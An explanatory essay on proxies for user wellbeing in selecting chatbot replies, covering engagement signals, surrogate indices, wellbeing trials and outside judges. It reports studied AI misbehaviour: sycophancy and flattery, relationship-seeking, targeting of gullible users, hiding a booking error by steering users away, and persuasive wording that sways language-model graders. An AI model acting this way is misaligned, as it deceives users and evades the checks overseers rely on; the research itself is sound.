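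A company can't directly observe how well someone's life is going, so it has to choose a proxy. Companies and researchers have proposed at least six.

| Measurement | What the company records | How a reply could raise it without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether the user is still active after, say, thirty days | Making the user attached |
| Repeat use | How often the user comes back | Leaving the problem half solved |
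| Delayed satisfaction | A rating some days or weeks later | Persuading the user that things went well |
| Regret | Whether the user wishes they had chosen differently | Talking the user out of anything they could regret |
| Progress towards goals | Steps towards what the user said they wanted | Steering the user to easier goals |
| Wellbeing scales | Standard questionnaires, before and after | Lowering what the user expects from life |

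Psychologists call a wellbeing scale validated when they have checked that its answers are consistent and agree with other evidence, such as a clinician's diagnosis. One validated scale, the WHO-5, asks about mood and energy over the past two weeks.

Retention and repeat use are easy to collect because companies already log who opens their apps. The other four usually require asking people, and many don't answer. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) write in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that platforms using recommender systems, the software that picks posts and videos, noticed that clicks and likes diverged from users' longer-term interests. The platforms switched to optimizing for "long-term value", but measured it mostly as retention and continued engagement. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, but treats daily,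 weekly or monthly return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

People return to useful things, but also to things they can't leave alone. And a good answer about the restaurant might settle the question, so the user has no reason to come back that week.

### Meta's heart emoji

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot for Meta on a signal they chose partly for its link to retention. They compared three reactions that users can leave on a reply: thumbs-up, thumbs-down, and a heart that Meta calls a Love Reaction. In a regression that controlled for factors such as how many prompts a person sent on their first day, the heart best predicted that a new user would still be active eight to fourteen days after starting.

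Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of replies. The team trained a scorer to predict the chance of a heart, using a million logged replies, a tenth of which had hearts. They then used that scorer, alongside others for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. At each step the model generated four candidate replies and learned from the best, which is best-of-n applied to training. In an A/B test on real users, the weight on the heart scorer made a large difference.

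| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to leave hearts on cheerful messages that close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained model repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The biggest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The team also found that the scorer was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones.

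The team used retention only to pick which emoji to predict, and the training then rewarded an immediate reaction. Hearts probably correlate with retention because people who enjoy the app both leave more hearts and stay longer. If so, getting someone to leave more hearts wouldn't necessarily make them stay longer. Han and colleagues mention training on retention or trust as future work, but warn that very long-term signals are hard to model.

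A selection layer using the same scorer could increase goodbyes without any training. If 0.72% of replies contain a "bye" and the layer always picks such a reply when one appears among four independent candidates, the share rises to about 2.8%, the same as under the heaviest training.

### Turning a later outcome into a score for one reply

Selecting for long-run wellbeing requires a scorer that can estimate how a reply now will affect the user months later. Economists have a method that partly solves this problem by using short-term outcomes to estimate long-term effects. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) studied a job-training programme in California whose effects on employment took nine years to observe directly. It showed that the first six quarters of employment data could have been used to estimate the nine-year effect, and that the standard errors would have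 been 35% smaller.

Let $W$ be the treatment a person got, $X$ what the researchers knew about them beforehand, $S$ the early signals and $Y$ the late outcome. From older records that contain both $S$ and $Y$, the researchers fit the surrogate index, which is the average late outcome for people with given early signals:

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s, X=x].$$

In a new experiment $Y$ doesn't exist yet. The researchers put each person's early signals into $\mu$ and compare the groups:

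$$\hat\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid W=0].$$

A company could adapt this for a selection layer in four steps.

1. It sends a wellbeing scale to a sample of users three months after a conversation. Their answers are $Y$.
2. It fits $\mu$ to predict those answers from the first week's signals, such as whether the user came back, how they rated the advice a few days later, and whether they did what they had planned.
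3. It computes $\mu$ for the much larger number of users who never got the long survey.
4. It fits a scorer that reads a conversation and a candidate reply and predicts $\mu$, because at reply time even the first week's signals don't exist.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) does something close to the last two steps for price discounts. It uses the surrogate index to help choose an action for each customer, with content consumption and short-term revenue as the early signals of long-term retention and revenue.

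*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. First, the experiment must assign treatments independently of how people would have fared anyway. Second, the link between early signals and late outcomes must be the same in the old records as in the new experiment, an assumption economists call comparability. Third, once a person's early signals and background are known, their treatment must not help predict the late outcome, an assumption called surrogacy. For a chatbot, surrogacy means that any effect a reply has on the user's later life must show up in the first week's signals.

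A short-term signal stops being a valid surrogate for long-run wellbeing when the assistant can influence the signal without improving wellbeing. Suppose that in a provider's records, users who come back within a week score 0.30 standard deviations higher on wellbeing three months later than users who don't, mostly because the advice helped them. The warm reply about the restaurant raises the chance of coming back from 50% to 60%, so the index credits it with $0.10 \times 0.30 = 0.03$ standard deviations of wellbeing. But the extra users came back because they liked the assistant's company, and nothing else in their lives improved. The index can't distinguish returns caused by attachment from returns caused by good advice.

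Even the 0.30 is doubtful, because cheerful people may be more likely both to return and to be doing well in three months, whatever the chatbot writes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that hidden causes of this kind make the method overestimate long-term effects. They can also produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention.

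Selection also makes old and new records harder to compare. The old records describe replies that no layer had picked for their effect on return visits. Once a layer favours such replies, more of the people who return will be attached users, and the old 0.30 will no longer hold. Refitting the index on new data would correct the number, but the new answers would come from people the layer had already influenced.

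More early signals help, since a sleep diary or a count of evenings spent with friends might distinguish the attached users from those the advice helped. The company could also learn the link from past experiments that measured both short-run and long-run effects. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, distinguishes this approach from fitting on observational records. Random assignment deals with the cheerful users by spreading them evenly across the groups, but each experiment has to be big enough to detect a change in wellbeing.

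### Forty thousand people per group

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people in each. For $d = 0.02$ that is 39,200. An effect this small would be imperceptible to any one person but could matter across hundreds of millions of users.

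If the company measures everyone's wellbeing beforehand and that score correlates at 0.8 with the later one, adjusting for it cuts the sample needed to about 14,000 people per group. If only 40% of people answer the second survey, the company must enrol about 35,000 per group, and those who answer may be doing better than those who don't.

A large company can run an experiment of that size to compare two selection layers, but comparing single replies would take far more people. If a user gets 200 replies in a month and together they change the user's wellbeing by 0.02 standard deviations, each reply contributes about 0.0001 on average. Detecting an effect that small would take roughly 1.6 billion people per group. A scorer can pool many similar replies, and a few replies surely matter far more than the average, but long-run wellbeing is still much easier to use for checking a whole layer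 than for labelling the replies it chooses between.

### What moved in the trials

The randomised trials so far have been much smaller than that. They mostly found that wellbeing hardly changed, while the signals a company would be tempted to use instead changed a good deal.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Eight groups discussed a health, career or relationship problem, under prompts that varied in how safety-minded, actionable and personalised the advice was. A ninth group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, against 60% in the hobby group. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower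 than the hobby group on a combined wellbeing measure. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04).

Participants who followed the advice reported greater gains in wellbeing than those who ignored it, but so did people who followed advice about their hobbies. Someone who is ready to make changes may both take advice and feel better anyway. A surrogate index fitted to these records would treat following advice as a sign of later wellbeing. In an exploratory analysis, more flattery from the model was also associated with participants following its advice more, so such an index could reward flattery. People don't adopt just any advice, though. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longer study of personal advice, cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

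Luettgau and colleagues tested one conversation per person. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with a version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that researchers can add or subtract, to vary how much the model sought a relationship with the user by joking, claiming feelings and sharing things about itself.

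At the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of helpfulness didn't differ. The relationship-seeking versions also left people 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended and 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more and like it less over the month. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person fell into that group.

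None of this changed wellbeing detectably. The effect was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are too wide to rule out an effect of 0.02 in either direction. People who spent the month on emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06) than those who discussed politics, even though they liked their conversations more at the start.

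Waiting a month removed 62% of the relationship-seeking versions' advantage in how engaging people found them, so a delayed rating corrects part of the error in an immediate one, though people still found those versions more engaging. The desire for future companionship is the worse problem, because a company that measures repeat use would count it as success. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of snacking and scrolling assumes that a person's thoughtful side decides whether to open the app. That assumption looks optimistic given the participants who wanted the AI more and liked it less.

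Heavy use may be a warning sign. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They varied the topic and whether people typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to an emotionally engaging one. People who used it longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people at the end, after adjusting for their starting levels.

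The researchers didn't assign people to longer or shorter use, so lonely people may have talked longer. There was also no group without a chatbot. The engaging voice, which people used the most, was associated with slightly less loneliness and dependence than text after controlling for time spent. The study therefore doesn't show that more use does harm, only that a company can't assume its heaviest users are the ones it serves best.

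*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. The numbers here are from the 2025 preprint, which includes two experiments with 1,604 people in total; The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that *Science* published a version with three experiments in 2026. In one of the preprint's experiments, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable.

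Participants who used the agreeable model were 25% more certain that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. So the ratings and willingness to return that a company would take for satisfaction rose in the same conversations that made people less willing to repair a relationship.

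The comparison has a weakness because the other model's instructions called the user's behaviour "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". That model is therefore closer to the discouraging reply about the restaurant than to the balanced one. Some of the gap may come from it pushing people to apologise for things they hadn't done wrong. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the chat, so it is unknown whether anyone's friendships were worse off a year later.

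### An opt-in wellbeing mode

Two papers from 2026 argue that developers should aim at the long run anyway. Denton and colleagues at Google call the habit of training models on people's immediate preferences "alignment myopia". They describe how things that feel good at first can later harm people's thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. One of their examples is a year-long study of cancer specialists, in which AI first made the doctors more productive and then gradually eroded their expertise. A survey in the first month would have shown high satisfaction, and a wellbeing scale might never have detected the loss of skill.

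They acknowledge that diary studies and panels that follow people for months don't scale well, and that it is hard to attribute a change in someone's life to one model behaviour when so much else is going on. They want new infrastructure for turning such evidence into training objectives but don't say what the objective would be.

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies offer at least one widely available mode that users can switch on and that the companies optimize for long-term wellbeing. The user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge who does as asked, a collaborator who thinks along with them, or a coach who challenges them. When the assistant pushes back, it would give a brief reason tied to the user's own goals or to the evidence, and the user could overrule it.

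Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about whether someone is interested in them. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer once, but when the assistant repeats it every few days for weeks, it delays the user in facing the facts. No rating of a single reply will penalise that. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of signal that might, in order of increasing cost.

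The easiest signals to measure are features of a reply that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty, inviting them to see the other person's side, and comforting them without endorsing their account. A selection layer could score these today with one model call per candidate reply. But these features are proxies, and strong selection for perspective-taking will favor replies that just add "have you considered how they feel?", much as Meta's model added "bye". Researchers would also have to check that the features predict outcomes that matter.

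Value models use the first part of a conversation to predict how it will turn out. They share the surrogate index's weakness, because a conversation can start out looking promising for the wrong reasons. The signal that takes the most resources to collect comes from comparing whole conversations by how they ended, for example in clarity or in regret. It can't score a single reply, but a company could use it to compare two selection layers over several months.

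Anderson and colleagues doubt that product changes alone will be enough while the underlying model still learns to please. The same doubt applies to selection layers, since even one tuned for wellbeing can only choose among that model's replies.

### Who decides what is good for the user?

The obvious objection to selecting for long-run wellbeing is that it is paternalistic. A user who asks for encouragement and gets a lesson in perspective-taking has reason to be annoyed, and a company that picks replies for people's own good replaces their idea of a good life with its own. A target based on thumbs-ups at least lets users judge the replies themselves.

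Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, know what it aims at, and be able to override it or switch it off. Ordinary preference optimization would remain the default. That answers much of the objection, since people often hire coaches or ask friends to be honest with them, and we don't consider this tyrannical. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want companies to audit both.

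Someone who turns on the coach mode on a Sunday afternoon will be tempted to override it at midnight, when they most want reassurance. If the company then tunes the mode so that fewer people override it, the score depends on the immediate reaction again. A user could choose a setting that takes a day to switch off, but that is easier to criticise as paternalistic. People who are sure that their neighbours are spying on them are also unlikely to sign up for a mode that might disagree with them.

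Choosing the mode also doesn't settle what it measures. Anderson and colleagues name two established instruments for evaluating it, the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers flourishing in several areas such as relationships and meaning. They propose using these to judge a study as a whole, alongside outcomes specific to the decision. The two can give different results for the same person. A user who loses half their savings but becomes a partner in a friend's restaurant might score higher on meaning and lower on satisfaction. Denton and colleagues point out that standards of wellbeing differ between people and cultures, and warn against replacing immediate preferences with one fixed idea of welfare. A company could let each user choose the scale, but few users will want to compare psychometric instruments before asking for advice.

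A second objection, less familiar but probably more serious for a selection layer, is that a longer horizon leaves more room to change the user. A score taken a minute after a reply can reward it for putting the user in a good mood, while one taken a year later can reward it for turning the user into someone who gives higher-scoring answers to the questionnaire. One of the five statements on the Satisfaction with Life Scale is, roughly, that the person has got the important things they want from life. Their agreement rises if they get more of those things, but also if they come to want less.

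Carroll and colleagues prove the same for planning systems, which benefit from changing a person's values only when they look far enough ahead. A selection layer doesn't plan, but a scorer that predicts next year's questionnaire answers does some of the planning for it by giving a higher score today to the reply that starts the change. A month is long enough for people to change. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants with relationship-seeking versions moved 14 points from seeing their AI as a tool towards seeing it as a friend. Their belief that AI systems really are conscious rose by 5 points, which didn't happen after a single conversation.

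Measuring wellbeing over a shorter period to avoid this would miss the harms that arrive late, which are the reason for looking ahead. It would partly help to measure things that a change of attitude can't improve, such as money left in the account, an exam passed, or a skill tested without the assistant. Progress towards goals recorded before the conversation would also qualify, but it has the same drawback as a frozen record of values. For the cancer specialists, a test of diagnosis without AI would have been a better measure than any questionnaire. It's hard to think of a measure like this for the grieving son or daughter.

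### Ranking the four replies by their long-run results

The numbers below are invented. The chances that each reply leads the user to invest everything, a tenth or nothing come from the earlier hindsight example. Assume that, compared with investing nothing, investing everything raises wellbeing by 0.10 standard deviations after six months, when the restaurant is new and the user is proud of it. After three years, when 45% of such restaurants have closed, it lowers wellbeing by 0.15 on average. Investing a tenth raises wellbeing by 0.05 after six months and by 0.03 after three years. After three years, 45% of those who invested everything regret their choice, as do 10% of those who invested a tenth and 15% of those who invested nothing.

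| Reply | Returns within 30 days | Wellbeing at six months | Wellbeing at three years | Regret at three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% | +0.035 | 0.000 | 15.5% |
| Discouraging | 40% | +0.015 | −0.012 | 17.5% |
| Warm | 60% | +0.045 | −0.036 | 22.5% |
| Enthusiastic | 55% | +0.065 | −0.066 | 28.5% |

The warm reply ranks first on retention. The enthusiastic one ranks first on wellbeing at six months, because most of the restaurants that will fail haven't failed yet. On both wellbeing at three years and regret, the balanced reply ranks first and the enthusiastic one last. The same questionnaire, sent to the same people, therefore produces nearly opposite rankings at six months and three years, and a company with a product to ship is much more likely to wait only six months.

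Even after waiting three years, the company would have trouble ranking the replies. Detecting the difference between the balanced and enthusiastic replies takes about 3,600 people per group. Detecting the 0.012 difference between the balanced and discouraging replies takes about 109,000 per group, all of whom must be asking whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant.

The warm reply's wellbeing scores reflect only the money, as they did when simulated futures supplied the ratings. Adding the effect of attachment might not change them, since Kirk and colleagues found no detectable effect on wellbeing after a month of using relationship-seeking AI. In the table, attachment affects only the return-visits column, where it counts in the reply's favour.

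## Does a judge outside the conversation solve the problem?

Return visits, later ratings and wellbeing questionnaires all depend on the user, so a reply that changes the user can raise any of them. A selection layer could instead score candidate replies by the approval of a third-party judge (a person, panel or model outside the conversation). The judge isn't personally involved in the user's situation and doesn't rely on the assistant for company, so a reply that cheers the user up or makes them attached doesn't automatically win the judge's approval.

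### The judges and what they read

| Judge | What the judge reads | What the verdict rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rater | The conversation and two or more replies, usually for a few minutes | The company's guidelines and the rater's own taste |
| Expert, such as a financial adviser | The same, perhaps with time to check the facts | Professional training |
| Language model with written principles | The conversation, the replies and the principles | The principles, and habits from the model's training |
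| Preference model | The conversation and one reply | Earlier comparisons between replies, which developers trained it to predict |
| Panel | Whatever its members read | The members' verdicts and a rule for combining them |

Only the models can judge answers at reply time, because nobody can read four answers in a second or two. Paid raters and experts instead compare replies from past conversations, and developers fit a preference model to their verdicts. A selection layer built on human judges therefore relies on a prediction of what they would approve of, and the prediction can be wrong for conversations unlike the ones they read.

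All of these judges work from text, which doesn't show whether the restaurant later closed or what the user left out. When someone asks for advice about a quarrel, the judge gets the same one-sided account as the assistant.

### How much influence does an outside judge remove?

Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has a lot of information about its user and none about the annotator who will grade it. In training, it can therefore learn which approach works on which kind of user, but only what works on annotators in general.

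Their experiment with simulated users shows how much that information matters. The model learned to target the 2% of users who would reward harmful encouragement. Those users differed from the rest only in how they gave feedback and in some background text, which implied, for example, that a therapist could easily convince them. The model still picked them out when the background didn't describe them as gullible. Its scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language were the same as before training, so a company that checked only those scores would have found nothing wrong.

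This happened in training, but a selection layer that predicts thumbs-ups could produce some of the same targeting, because its scorer takes the user's background as input along with the reply. A judge's approval doesn't reward this targeting, since it doesn't rise when the user is easier to fool. Williams and colleagues note an exception for annotators who hold the conversation themselves, because the model can then pick up information about them as it would about a user.

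The size of the benefit depends on whether the same things sway the judge and the user. Write $q$ for the quality of the advice, $m_u$ for the part of the user's reaction that comes from being influenced, and $m_J$ for the part of the judge's approval that comes from the judge being influenced. Suppose that all three vary among the candidates by the same standard deviation $\sigma$, that they follow normal distributions, and that $q$ is independent of the other two. The best of four draws lies on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. If the layer selects on the user's reaction, $q + m_u$, the winning reply has an $m_u$ that exceeds the average by

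$$1.03 \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma} \approx 0.73\,\sigma.$$

If the selection layer selects on the judge's approval, $q + m_J$, the gain in $m_u$ is $0.73\,\rho\,\sigma$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $m_u$ and $m_J$. The gain in quality is $0.73\,\sigma$ whether it selects on the judge's approval or the user's reaction. So using the outside judge improves the advice just as much, but rewards influence on the user only $\rho$ times as much.

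$\rho$ is probably low for the user who suspects the neighbours of spying. They like a reply that confirms the suspicion because they already hold it, and a judge who doesn't hold it has no such reason to like the reply. Reflective endorsement handled this case badly, since the user may never change their mind. But $\rho$ will be high for anything that impresses nearly everyone.

### Best of 32 against a preference model

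One experiment tested best-of-n selection with an outside judge on exactly the kind of conversation where influence is a worry. Sharma and colleagues, who studied disempowerment in conversations with Claude, built it in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with an invitation to go wrong, for example a user asking the assistant to confirm a suspicion or to tell them what to do.
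2. Claude Haiku 4.5, under instructions that pushed it towards disempowering replies, answered each conversation ten times. The researchers kept the 360 conversations that most reliably drew such replies.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of the 360, and Opus 4.5 graded whether each reply supported disempowerment.
4. A preference model about the size of Sonnet 4.5, trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, picked the best of $n$ replies, with $n$ rising to 32.

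For comparison, the researchers also simulated one scorer that always avoids disempowering replies and one that always selects them.

Stronger selection with the real preference model barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. A scorer fitted to users' thumbs-ups would probably have done worse, since thumbs-ups were more common in conversations with disempowerment potential. But a better scorer could have lowered the rate much more. If half the replies to a prompt are disempowering, a scorer that avoids them whenever possible needs only four candidates to bring the rate down to about 6%.

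The grader was noisy. The researchers found replies that received different grades with no apparent difference between them, and pairs with identical advice where the grade depended only on an added phrase such as "but you know best". They warn that the true effect may be smaller than the measured one. Random errors can also hide an effect. If the grader mislabels 15% of replies in each direction, a real shift of 10 percentage points shows up as 7, so the flat result is weaker evidence of a neutral judge than it looks.

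The researchers also include some pairs in which the preference model preferred the reply that the grader called disempowering. In one, a tired user who hasn't eaten by 1 pm and has a report due at 5 pm asks the assistant to decide for them. One reply, which scores 0.838, orders them to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. The other, which scores −0.139, gives nearly the same advice but adds that the user knows their own situation better and asks which option sounds more doable. Many people would side with the preference model, because a decision may help someone who can't think straight and asks for one. The preference model's measured performance therefore depends on what the grader counts as disempowering, and the grader is also an outside judge.

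### When the judge only vetoes

A judge can be used only to reject unacceptable replies, while another signal determines the choice among the rest. Williams and colleagues tried this as a safeguard when training models on simulated user feedback. In each round, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, read the conversations and vetoed harmful ones, removing them from the training data even if the user had liked the reply. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a set of written principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff. In another version, they used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do.

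The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking task, the judge stopped the model from claiming that a booking had gone through when the tool had returned an error. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking without mentioning the error, and the judge didn't object. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

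The judge often missed this subtle kind of harm, both in the booking task and in a task where users asked whether to try something risky. It removed much of the harmful material in two other tasks, where users wanted encouragement for things like drug use or agreement with extreme political views, but the model still learned to behave harmfully in those tasks from the borderline conversations that passed.

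A selection layer learns nothing from borderline replies unless the company later trains on the winners. The booking result applies more directly. Suppose one candidate reply admits the error, one claims success, one questions the trip and one asks for more details. The veto removes the false claim of success, but if the layer ranks the rest by predicted thumbs-ups, the reply questioning the trip could easily beat the one admitting the error. Still, the layer can pick such a reply only when the model happens to write one, whereas training made the model steer users regularly.

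Scoring replies only by the judge's approval would remove the selection layer's bias towards whatever pleases the user, and so towards the steering reply over the honest one. But if the judge couldn't tell the two apart, the layer would still send the steering reply some of the time.

### What sways a language model that judges

Language models are the cheapest outside judges, and researchers have measured how easily wording sways them. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to score wrong solutions to maths problems from 0 to 5. They then added a persuasive sentence to each solution without changing the mathematics. For example, they used flattery (praising the judge's expertise) or an appeal to authority (mentioning that an expert had checked the work).

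All 14 judges were susceptible. The most effective technique told the judge that the solution matched its own past assessments. Where it worked, it raised scores by 3.55% on average, and the largest single increase was 8%. Appeals to pity often backfired. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant, since the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was swayed more often than the 8-billion one. When one judge compared two solutions side by side, adding the most effective sentence to one set raised that set's share of wins from 36% to 42%.

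On a five-point scale, 3.55% is little more than a tenth of a point. Even a lead that small can decide which reply the layer selects, but a reply to someone asking about their savings has no reason to mention the judge's past assessments. Replies that do so will hardly ever appear among the candidates unless developers train the model on the judge's scores.

Confident wording is a bigger problem, because it appears on its own. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5 to write a more confident and a more hesitant version of 504 papers submitted to an AI conference, keeping the scientific content the same. Six language models then reviewed both versions. All six scored the confident version higher more often than the hesitant one, 1.3 times as often for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 7.0 times as often for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At the researchers' threshold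 for acceptance, Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers, and only the hesitant version of 2.8%.

Most of this came from reviewers penalizing hedging. All six scored the hesitant versions lower than the original papers, while only two scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals. But the hesitant versions were extreme, with 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals. They also did worst on an automatic check of factual consistency, scoring 0.895 compared with 0.965 for the confident versions. Enough hedging weakens a claim, so the reviewers may have been right to mark down some of the hesitant versions.

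Sonnet 4.6 showed this bias even though its scores for the original papers agreed with human reviewers' scores slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other (0.882 versus 0.835). A company that validates its judge only by checking agreement with people could therefore miss the bias.

Formatting and length can also affect a judge's choice. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers that deserved a tie. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other, so an unbiased judge would score zero. Formatting here means Markdown, which produces headings, bullet points and bold text. All five models are now more than a year old.

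| Judge | Preference for formatted text | Preference for longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who judged thirty of the formatting pairs preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time, while four of the five models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. If users are as indifferent to bullet points as these two people, the models' preference for them has a low $\rho$ and wastes selection on something that does little good or harm. A preference for confident replies could do more harm. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research in which a confident tone raised people's trust even in wrong answers, so a layer whose judge favours confidence will send users more of the replies that persuade them most. A claim checker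 would catch a false statement in such a reply, but not the tone.

The defences work in some settings and fail in others. The best of the nine that Soumik compared asked the judge to reason step by step and score five criteria, then repeated the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human verdicts by 11.5 percentage points, and the best result for any model was 71.0% agreement. Hwang and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning tended to make judges easier to persuade, because they worked the persuasive sentence into their justifications. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion helped against only some techniques. In preliminary tests, Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that changing the reviewers' instructions did not change the direction or significance of the effects.

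The most promising result is in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which made one of two candidates sound more assertive. With an ordinary judging procedure, this shifted the probability of the verdict by 4 to 11 percentage points. One alternative procedure cut the shift to between 0 and 2 points, but another increased it to between 8 and 14. Because a defence that sounds sensible can increase the shift, a designer would have to test the chosen procedure on the chosen judge, with conversations like those of real users.

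### Panels, and approval from opposed groups

If one judge has quirks, a company can ask several and average their scores. This works to the extent that the quirks differ. Suppose each judge's bias has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the biases of any two judges have correlation $c$. The average of $k$ judges then has a bias with variance

$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right).$$

With $c = 0.6$, five judges reduce the standard deviation by only 18%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 23%. Language models learn from much the same text, so they often make the same errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three cheap language-model judges made nearly all of the errors that another judge, JEV, was most confident in. Soumik cites one study in which varied panels judged more reliably and another in which adding perspectives amplified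 some biases.

A panel can also require agreement between groups that usually disagree. Let $A_g(y)$ be the average approval that group $g$ gives to reply $y$. The score is then the approval of the least satisfied group:

$$S(y) = \min_g A_g(y).$$

A reply that delights one side and angers the other scores badly, whereas an average could still rank it first. Community Notes, the feature on X that adds context to misleading posts, uses a more elaborate version. Its software models the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

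$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $i_u$ is how generous the rater is. The software estimates $f_u$ and $f_n$, the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, from past ratings. The product $f_u f_n$ accounts for the approval that a note gets from people who share its outlook, and $i_n$ is the remaining approval. A note needs a high $i_n$ to appear.

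A selection layer would have to predict $i_n$, since nobody has rated a new reply. Choosing the groups is also harder for personal advice than for politics. For the restaurant, the opposed groups might be savers and risk-takers, but a question about a quarrel with a sister has no obvious opposed groups. Requiring agreement also protects only against influence that affects the groups differently. Savers and risk-takers may both be impressed by a confident tone and like to hear that they are good friends.

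### The same judge can push either way

There is little evidence of how an outside judge affects users of chat products. Social media provides a much better test. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran a selection layer with an outside judge on real people's feeds. *Science* published the study in 2025, but the figures here are from the preprint.

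The judge was a language model with a written standard. It counted how many of eight antidemocratic or hostile attitudes each political post expressed, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperating with the other party, and classed posts with at least four as hostile. In the summer before the 2024 US election, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used X through a browser extension that could rerank their feeds. The feeds stayed unchanged for three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts down in one experiment and added more of them in the other. Each experiment had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

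| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party (0 to 100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |

The researchers equate the shifts in warmth with about three years' worth of change in how Americans feel about the other party. The shifts are about as large as the 2.32 points that Hackenburg and colleagues' selection layer added to a chatbot's persuasiveness, though the scales differ. The estimates are uncertain, with an interval of 0.15 to 4.06 for the increase in warmth. The researchers measured warmth the day after the experiment, and the change in anger didn't show up in the final survey. Everyone in the sample supported a party and used X on a computer. Posts by strangers also differ from a reply written for one person.

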